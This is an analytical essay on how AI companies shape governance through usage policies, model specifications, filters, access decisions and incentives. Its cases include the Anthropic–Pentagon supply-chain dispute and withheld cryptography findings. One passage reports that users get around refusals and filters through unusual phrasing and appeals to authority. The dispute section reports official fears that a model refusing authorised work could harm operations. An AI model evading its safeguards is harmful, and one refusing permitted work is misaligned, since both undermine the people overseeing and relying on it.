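# How companies and universities shape AI governance through their own incentives

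## Who builds frontier AI, and who decides how it is used?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract or answering a question about a rash. A few companies build nearly all frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Universities study these models and train many of the people who build them, but they seldom build their own.

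AI governance is broader than regulation and covers all the rules and decisions that determine how people build, release and use AI. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook, stresses that it includes "much more than acts of governments", including norms and habits that develop in any part of society. Dafoe also separates a descriptive sense (whatever shapes the technology) from a normative one (arrangements that lead to good decisions). The descriptive sense is the useful one for asking who decides, because careless rules also govern people.

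Some of these rules are laws, which a legislature or regulator makes and a court can enforce against an unwilling company. Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry sets and enforces for itself. The main example in frontier AI is the safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It adds that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

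AI companies make many decisions that people don't think of as policy. They set a model's price, choose which countries to sell it in and which languages to test it in, and decide how long to keep users' conversations. These decisions look like product management inside the company, but they work much like rules for users, who usually get no hearing or appeal.

### The notable models of 2025

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 95 "notable" AI models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities built five together, a university working without a company built one, and two came from elsewhere. The counts come from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, as it stood on 12 February 2026.

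Five companies released 54 of the 95 models in the tally: OpenAI 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and Elon Musk's xAI five. The United States produced 50 and China 30, followed by South Korea with five and Britain, France and Canada with one each. Tsinghua University in Beijing is listed for four models and the University of Illinois for three, presumably mostly as partners in collaborations.

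How a developer releases a model matters as much as who built it, because the form of release determines who controls the model afterwards. The most common form in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 models, was access through an application programming interface (API). The model stays on computers that the company runs, and customers send it requests over the internet. The company can monitor the traffic, refuse a customer, and change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own hardware. The developer then has no practical way to take it back. Open weights with no restriction on use were the second most common form of release.

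Disclosure has shrunk as well. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and published it as open source for four. In 2020, about as many models came with open training code as without any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing parameter counts, training data size and training time for several of their largest models. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades major developers on how much they disclose, dropped from 58 to 40 in a year. Stanford HAI points out that reduced disclosure makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results, audit development or check a company's safety claims. Regulators will also often have to start by asking a firm how it trained its model.

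These counts need some care, because "notable" is a curator's label. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the group's account of its selection rules, a model qualifies if it meets any one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 citations (a public data page from Epoch AI gives 1,000 instead);
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
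- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark, meaning a standard test;
- historical importance, or the judgement of Epoch's staff that the model is as notable as the rest.

The tests for cost and for users almost inevitably favour companies. A university group that trains a small model on a modest budget has to qualify through a benchmark record, the staff's discretion or citations, which take years to accumulate. Epoch tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but lesser ones can wait for months, and its coverage is best for language and vision. The academic share for 2025 is therefore probably a little higher than one in 95, but only a very large correction would change the picture. The bias also matters less for frontier models, which Epoch AI's *Overview* of the database defines as those that were among the top ten by training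 compute (the amount of calculation used to train them) when they came out. Stanford HAI estimates that the models with the most training compute all come from industry.

A bigger limitation is that the count gives every model equal weight, so a weather forecaster that leads its small field counts as much as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The count also leaves out who owns the computing power that builders depend on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all of their computing power from cloud providers. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. This dependence may give the providers leverage over the laboratories, although Epoch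 AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier laboratories.

### How the work moved out of universities

Until the early 2000s, universities and companies did roughly equal shares of AI research, according to Brian Eastwood's article for MIT's Sloan School of Management. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay on the legal and security analysis website Just Security, reports that universities still released most machine-learning models as late as 2014, but that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models Stanford tracked.

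An early sign came in 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, sold Google a start-up that had grown out of his laboratory and went to work there with two of his graduate students. The year before, their image-recognition program AlexNet had shown how much deep learning could do. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and the models tend to improve with more data and computing power. Once that was clear, the advantage passed to whoever could pay for more of both.

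Computing power was the resource universities could least afford. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and according to Just Security, Google spent as much on a single subsidiary, DeepMind. The same pressure affected OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to work free of any need for financial return. A little over three years later, it adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise money for computing power and staff. Data gave large firms a further advantage. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) describes how companies such as Facebook, Google and Amazon hold proprietary datasets that outsiders cannot get.

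Industry also paid top researchers more. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau records of their jobs and earnings. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. After adjustment for inflation, annual earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while those for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Moves out of academia sped up around 2017, when a paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The increase came from young researchers, who mostly went to large, long-established firms and seldom to start-ups.

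The match in timing suggests a causal link but doesn't prove one. The study also defines "industry" as any employer outside higher education, which will include some non-profit laboratories. The data series end before the boom that followed ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so they are limited evidence about the present market.

### What universities still supply

Universities train much of the research staff at AI companies. Around 70% of new AI PhDs were going to industry by the time of Just Security's essay, up from about 20% two decades earlier. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) warns that this flow leaves fewer experts for public-interest research. Researchers who move to industry also publish less and patent more.

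Universities still produce most AI publications, with 68.1% of the 2024 total against industry's 11.5%, excluding papers whose authors' affiliations are unknown. They also dominate Stanford HAI's yearly lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers. Industry's entries on those lists fell from 19 for 2022 to six for 2024, even as its share of notable models grew. Companies keeping more of their best work secret could explain this pattern, but other explanations are possible, and citation counts for recent years are still changing.

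Governments also draw on universities for evaluation and advice. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, is a professor at the Université de Montréal, and 17 of the report's 24 senior advisers are listed with a university affiliation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. Academics can evaluate a frontier model, but much of the evidence they use comes from the company that made it. The report puts an asterisk beside any reference that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one, including the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google issue about their own models.

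### Policy by default

*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) compares AI with the internet, which governments helped build. The internet's ancestor, ARPANET, began as a US Defense Department project that linked four university computers in 1969. Federal agencies defined the protocols, and universities built the technical base. Companies that entered in large numbers during the 1990s were building on these public foundations, and the state kept some control. With large language models, private firms laid the foundations themselves, using private capital, before governments had seriously asked how to govern the result. According to Kim, the direction of the technology then comes from "the momentum of whoever is already moving".

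Suppose no law governs whether a chatbot may advise people on the dose of a medicine. Users will still ask, and the chatbot will either answer or decline. The company determines which, either by training the model one way or the other or by never considering the question. It cannot leave the matter open until a legislature acts, so it sets policy by default. The broader claim is that where no rule exists, whoever controls the system decides how people may use it, and does so according to their own interests.

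Half of that claim is close to a truism, since whoever controls a system will in practice make the rules for it if nobody else has. The part about interests is a real hypothesis, but it can easily become unfalsifiable. If "interest" includes a founder's convictions, employees' goodwill and the fear of a lawsuit in ten years' time, any decision fits. The hypothesis can be tested by looking at what a company did when caution would have meant losing something it would notice, such as revenue or a lead over a rival. Another difficulty, which Kim raises, is that the companies themselves do not fully know what their models will be able to do. They make the models larger, observe what emerges and adjust. Some default policies may therefore serve nobody's interest, because they developed without anyone choosing them.

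Just Security's essay argues that the parties with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. States have the legal tools, but most fear that strict rules would drive the industry elsewhere. They also face a problem David Collingridge described half a century ago. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive.

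Companies need not govern AI by default. When genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, without trying to build rival crops. Kim takes this as proof that a state can set the rules for a technology it does not own. The European Union and China have legislated on AI, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, which affects who can build a frontier model.

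Open-weight developers also weaken the claim, since a company's refusal to allow some use holds only until a comparable model is free to download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. In hacking and other cyber skills, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A closed developer's restrictions may therefore delay a prohibited use by about half a year. But publishing the weights is also a company's decision, and it is unusually hard to undo.

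American companies' rules do not bind Chinese laboratories, whose own government has much closer ties to them. Lynch put the American lead in performance at only 2.7% in March 2026, even though Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States, but that comparison excludes state-run "guidance funds", which put an estimated $912 billion into various industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. The Chinese state has also used its power over the firms. Its campaign against large technology companies broke Alibaba, which produced 11 of the notable models of 2025, into six a few years earlier.

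## How do a company's own decisions become policy for everyone else?

A developer has five main ways to set rules for people outside the company. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. A model specification, which Anthropic calls a constitution, is a company's written statement of how the model itself should behave. Release and access decisions determine who gets the model and in what form. Refusals and filters block individual requests. A developer can also leave material about a dangerous subject out of a model's training to reduce the model's knowledge of it.

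The company writes all five, sometimes under pressure from a government. They differ in whom they bind, how they take effect and what an outsider can do about them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it takes effect | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Customers, and people who use products built on the model | Warnings, limits on use, closed accounts | At some companies; large customers can also negotiate beforehand |
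| Model specification | The model, and so everyone who uses it | Training | Usually none |
| Release and access | Everyone, including those the company leaves out | The company controls the servers or publishes the weights | Usually none |
| Refusals and filters | Anyone whose request resembles a forbidden one | Automatically, in the middle of a conversation | Rewording the request, or special access where a company offers it |
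| Gaps in training | Everyone who uses the model, including those who download it | The model lacks the knowledge | None, though users of open weights can try to train the material back in |

Only the usage policy works much like ordinary law, because a person can read it, break it and then face a penalty. The others take effect before anyone has broken a rule, and people may never find out that the rule existed.

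### Usage policies

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Nineteen were headquartered in the United States, and 12 released the weights of their main model. Klyman read each policy line by line, listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, and checked which policies contained each one. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's contained 46 each, and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute's contained only six.

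All 30 policies prohibited illegal content. Twenty-six named misinformation or disinformation and 26 named harassment, but only nine named political content, eight medical advice and seven weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited political campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not, so a candidate's staff could draft a leaflet that one company's rules allowed and another's prohibited.

More policies named misinformation than child sexual abuse material (21). Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That inference looks weak, because the study counted a prohibition only where a policy used nearly identical wording, and the general ban on illegal content already covers child abuse material. A company has more reason to spell out a ban on misinformation, because much of it is legal.

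The clauses about competition are better evidence of self-interest, because they do little for public safety. Sixteen developers barred customers from using a model to build a competing service, and six others barred customers from training other models on its output. Meta relaxed its own version in July 2024, and Klyman suggests it may have done so to gain market share.

Developers that run their models themselves can enforce their rules more easily than developers of open-weight models. Open-weight licences rely on copyright law, and it is unclear whether that law covers model weights. Both kinds of developer disclosed little about enforcement. Klyman drew on transparency reports from 14 developers, of which ten gave some general information about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained enforcement decisions to users. Google reported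 that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

Individual users cannot negotiate the terms, although corporate customers sometimes can. Outside researchers can break a developer's rules just by testing whether its model will break them. Klyman cites an earlier study in which none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work.

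These numbers are now out of date, and the clearest change since then concerns military customers. OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. By 2026 Anthropic's usage policy had an addendum for military and intelligence agencies, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a briefing for government contractors. The published policy is therefore only part of the rules, since an important customer may have its own version. Klyman had already warned that custom contracts could give regulators and the public a false idea of what a developer allows. Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index have also fallen, which gives little reason to think companies have become more open about enforcement, although the index covers much else.

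Some governments have taken over part of this job from companies. Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, and the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek repeat its language about "subverting state power" and overthrowing the socialist system. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but it does not require them to enforce those policies. A public authority may write stricter rules than a company would, but those rules are not necessarily better.

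### Rules inside the model

A usage policy sets rules for customers, whereas a model specification describes how the model itself should behave. Companies apply a specification largely through training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Klyman points out that rules for the model are generally broader than rules for users. Many developers, for example, train a model to be polite but don't forbid users from asking it for something rude.

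This breadth makes specifications unusually powerful as policy. They cover matters that statutes seldom address, such as how a chatbot should discuss a disputed election issue, and they affect people who have never signed or read them. In one attempt to widen the group that writes these rules, researchers surveyed Americans on how language models should behave and used the answers to adjust an Anthropic model. Klyman considers such efforts too limited to make the companies' authority legitimate, since the company still chooses which questions to ask and whether to adopt the answers.

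Refusals come from the model's training, while filters are usually separate programs that screen requests or answers. Both can block too much. A rule against content about illegal drugs hinders traffickers, but it may also hinder a charity that tells drug users how to avoid an overdose. Users have also found many ways around both refusals and filters, including unusual phrasing and appeals to authority. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports tests of simulated military targeting in which leading models seldom refused and no filter blocked a request, although Anthropic said the uses were clearly against its rules.

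Leaving material out of training limits a model more deeply than training it to refuse. OpenAI left out some erotic content when it built GPT-4, released in 2023. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot made a more consequential choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, which The Next Web reported cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November.

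Moonshot's omission matters because it is one of the few safeguards that still works after people download the model. A usage policy is nearly unenforceable once the weights are public, filters remain on the developer's servers, and users can retrain a model to stop refusing. To restore the missing knowledge, someone has to find the material and train the model on it. Even so, the model Moonshot released was far better at hacking than its predecessor. The omission probably also made the model somewhat less useful to people who test their own networks for weaknesses.

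A public authority with power over the release would have had to decide whether 81% was acceptable, or whether a test score was the right measure. It might have demanded more filtering, allowed access only through an API, or approved the release unchanged because defenders also benefit from a capable free model. Moonshot made that choice for people in every country where someone can download the file. Most of those people would have had no say in a decision by the Chinese government either.

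### Who gets access first

Anthropic took nearly the opposite course with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear evidence that it was much better at finding them. The same month, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

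A company has reason to restrict the release of a model that helps people exploit software flaws, because the model is more dangerous before the owners of important software have had time to repair them. But the company's choice of who gets early access also determines whose software gets attention first. A hospital without access gains protection only if its suppliers have it, or if someone else with access happens to examine the code the hospital relies on. The selected organisations may also gain a commercial advantage.

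A public authority could well have restricted the model too, but probably through a different procedure. An agency would normally need legal authority, criteria for choosing recipients, and reasons that a rejected applicant could challenge in court. Anthropic needed none of these to decide who could use its own product. Government agencies were also potential customers. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that a judge found the US government kept discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic while officials were calling the company a security risk.

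### What to tell the public

In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, companies have had to decide what knowledge to share as well as who can use a model. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact timing. According to the statement, there is no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

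VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, in private talks going back to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's AI testing centre that their progress was much faster than expected. The public heard about it on 2 December, when the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cyber agency learned of the threat from its US partner through classified channels, and that its technology chief referred questions about who had discovered it to the NSA.

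Withholding an attack until people can defend against it is common in computer security, so a public authority would probably have kept the methods secret too. But the NSA took a stricter view of the research itself and asked the companies to pause it. Accounts differ on whether they did. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, summarises a Reuters report that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the joint statement to mean that encryption tests were continuing. Both could be right if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but still tested each model before release.

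The companies also argued publicly against slowing legitimate research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that a slowdown would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument suits companies that want to keep working, but it is also a serious one, because American laboratories aren't the only ones with capable models. The main counterargument is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to advance its own.

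Academic cryptographers have a particular stake in the outcome. They trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, which OpenAI and Anthropic themselves call best practice, but outsiders cannot check findings whose methods are secret. The companies also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. For university researchers who rely on those models, this is a new restriction on research that no legislature voted for.

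Government control might restrict such a researcher further. According to Faisal's summary of the Reuters report, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses, and a first look for itself at any significant findings. The agency is hardly neutral, since it both breaks and protects codes, and early knowledge of a flaw would help it do both.

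VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If that is right, the government partly made some release decisions that look like the companies' own. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and mostly approves of it. But outsiders have even less to contest when the process is secret, because it isn't clear whose decision to challenge.

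### When the customer is the government

The most open clash over a company's rules began with a contract between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Claude has been part of federal contracting since 2024, and Anthropic won its first direct contract with the department in 2025. In talks about putting Claude on a departmental platform, officials asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

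In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it did not give way, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, or declare the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

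On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin found that the government had punished the company for publicly defending its restrictions, which was protected speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The department could still choose another supplier, but it could not use a security label to punish criticism.

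On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this statute did not require hostile intent by the supplier. The department only had to show that its concern was reasonable. Officials cited one agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic considered a breach of its terms. They worried that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

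The court looked closely at restrictions inside the model. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised work. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but a customer can ignore or renegotiate a contract term more easily than it can remove a trained refusal, and they treated that difference as a security matter.

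The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in departmental work, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

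In this case we know what a public authority would have decided, because the department wanted Claude available for every lawful use. Anthropic's two limits were therefore stricter than public policy. They were also narrow, since Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* notes that the US military had already used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

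Both sides had a democratic argument. The department held that private vendors should not dictate how the armed forces operate, and the armed forces answer to elected leaders. Anthropic's refusal left lawmakers free to legislate, and a supplier that declines a sale isn't obviously governing anyone. Congress could settle the questions of surveillance and autonomous weapons by statute. Instead, the department and Anthropic negotiated them as contract terms, and the people the government might watch had no say.

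### Who can object?

Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a useful test for all these cases by applying several ideas from political theory to existing forms of AI governance. One is legitimacy, which requires reasons that the people bound by a decision could reasonably accept. Another is non-domination, which Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. It requires that nobody hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. People affected by a decision must therefore be able in practice to challenge it, have it reviewed and get it overturned.

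Even sensible company rules do badly on this test. A charity can't appeal against a filter it doesn't know about, and a small utility had no chance to comment on who should get Mythos Preview. Klyman adds that no democratic process chose technology companies to decide what people may do with a general-purpose technology. Klyman also expects enforcement to favour majority views, because marginalised groups have fewer resources to persuade a company that their uses are acceptable. Social media companies have long faced similar complaints about their content rules.

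The usual reply is that someone has to decide, and the developer knows the most about the model. There is a good deal of truth in this. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before any regulator did because they were running the tests. An official who overrules a developer without understanding the system can also do damage. Judge Lin found that the defence department had based its risk assessment on a basic misunderstanding of how Anthropic's technology worked, which the company could easily have corrected.

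The developer's knowledge can help settle whether a model is reliable enough to select a target, but it gives Anthropic's engineers no special standing on how much surveillance a free society should accept. The reply also shows only that the developer may have to decide first, not that its decision should be final or that it may keep its reasons to itself. Anthropic could publish criteria for early access to a dangerous model and let an outside panel hear complaints. Secrecy is harder to avoid with a cryptographic flaw, but a review could still take place once people have upgraded their systems.

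A company might add that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. That is a fairly good option for the campaign staff with a leaflet to write, since developers' rules differ, and the defence department could also find another supplier. But switching chatbots doesn't help people who never chose the product, such as someone whose bank uses vulnerable encryption or whose movements a government tracks with AI.

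Public bodies don't always pass the test either. Rost rates non-domination as "strained" for the algorithms that some US courts use in sentencing, because defendants cannot inspect the system or effectively contest its inputs. Rost rates accountability as "strong" for the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices, where the agency reviews evidence before approval and can order recalls. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses, but they suggest that rights of inspection and review matter more than whether the decision-maker is public or private.

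An essay in Just Security by a founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, proposes independent bodies for AI with the power to bind companies. Each body would choose its own members, and an industry-wide fund would pay for it, so no single company could cut off the money. The essay concedes that a body that acts only on individual cases after harm has occurred would be too slow for AI, so it calls for a mandate to issue guidance in advance. The proposal depends on companies agreeing to give up some control, or on a law that makes them do so.

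## When is caution in a company's interest?

A cautious AI company may delay a finished model for weeks of testing, turn away a customer, or give safety researchers computing power that could have gone into the next model. The company can still benefit overall if caution attracts customers or keeps it out of court.

The most detailed recent evidence on these trade-offs comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells stock to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares in November. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so a company has reason to be truthful and to mention every danger it can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. A warning in the prospectus is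 therefore good evidence that Anthropic thinks a risk is possible, but weak evidence of how big it is.

### What rewards caution

Anthropic's main commercial argument is that businesses want safe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Sales are consistent with this. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend $100,000 a year or more with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. But many of them may just like the way Claude writes software. Business customers also have most reason to pay for caution that protects themselves. A bank, for example, will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records, but it gains little from one that refuses to help a stranger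 make a pathogen.

Liability is a second reason for caution, since a company that expects to pay for harm has reason to prevent it. Anthropic tells investors that people could sue it over harm from its models. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), it adds that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Without that insurance, liability gives a company less reason to prevent the worst accidents. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, a bigger one costs its shareholders nothing extra. Insurers often inspect dangerous businesses and charge careless ones more, but they won't do that for a risk they decline to cover.

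Reputation works in a similar way, except that AI companies partly share one. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. Each company therefore has a reason to care how its rivals behave. It also has a reason to leave the spending on caution to them, because a careful company pays for all of its own precautions but shares the benefit with everyone else.

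Employees can also press for caution, and skilled researchers are expensive to replace. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. Four days later, Amodei called on developers to slow the pace at which models improve. *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reports these events, but their order doesn't establish that the resignation caused the appeal. The article also reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, suspects some of the warnings were marketing before the share sales.

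A company may also hope that good behaviour will persuade legislators not to regulate it. Economists have developed a detailed theory of this motive, which is described after the game below. But caution can also provoke a government. Anthropic warns investors that its positions on AI safety could bring political backlash, and its dispute with the Pentagon is an obvious example. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could make customers delay or cancel purchases, however the courts rule.

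### What punishes it

The main penalty for caution is falling behind rivals. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A model therefore earns most of its money in a short period, and a delay is costly unless competitors wait too. Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to companies without similar limits. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw, it called safety work resource-intensive with an uncertain return, but predicted that the market would reward safe systems.

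Events in September show how hard it is to slow down alone. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's appeal, even though Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with it. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Reuters described as an answer to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said it wanted to slow down future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does. Yet a commercial developer can evidently decide that a release isn't worth the risk, even during a race, as OpenAI did when it halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety.

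Investors add to the pressure, though less clearly than one might expect. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some would value the stock lower because Anthropic has a legal duty to consider more than their profits. Anthropic then raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. The shares opened more than 30% above the offer price and then fell during the day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If investors did apply a discount, it was too small to prevent a successful sale.

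Anthropic's spending commitments may be the bigger constraint. By the end of September they totaled about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion per quarter. Anthropic must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity. It has to grow very quickly to afford them, and new models drive its growth. The commitments therefore make a long delay hard to afford, though Anthropic did postpone its next training run soon after the listing.

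### What directors owe, and to whom

In an ordinary American company, directors manage the business for the benefit of its shareholders. This leaves room for caution, because courts rarely overrule a board that believes safety will be profitable in the long run. Directors have less room when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum.

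Anthropic and OpenAI both use a different form, the public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

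"Balance" is a loose requirement. Delaware's statute protects a decision by informed and disinterested directors unless it was so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balance. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue for the injury, but can't sue the board for giving their interests too little weight. Anthropic's own explanation, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, likewise says that the corporate form permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it.

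Anthropic added the trust to fill this gap. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the shares they vote. They elect three of the seven directors, and ordinary shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, elect three more. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee has to consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. Trustees who disagree with management have to replace directors, and Gadinis doubts that they could always remove a majority. According to thezvi, founders and employees acting together can also overrule the trust.

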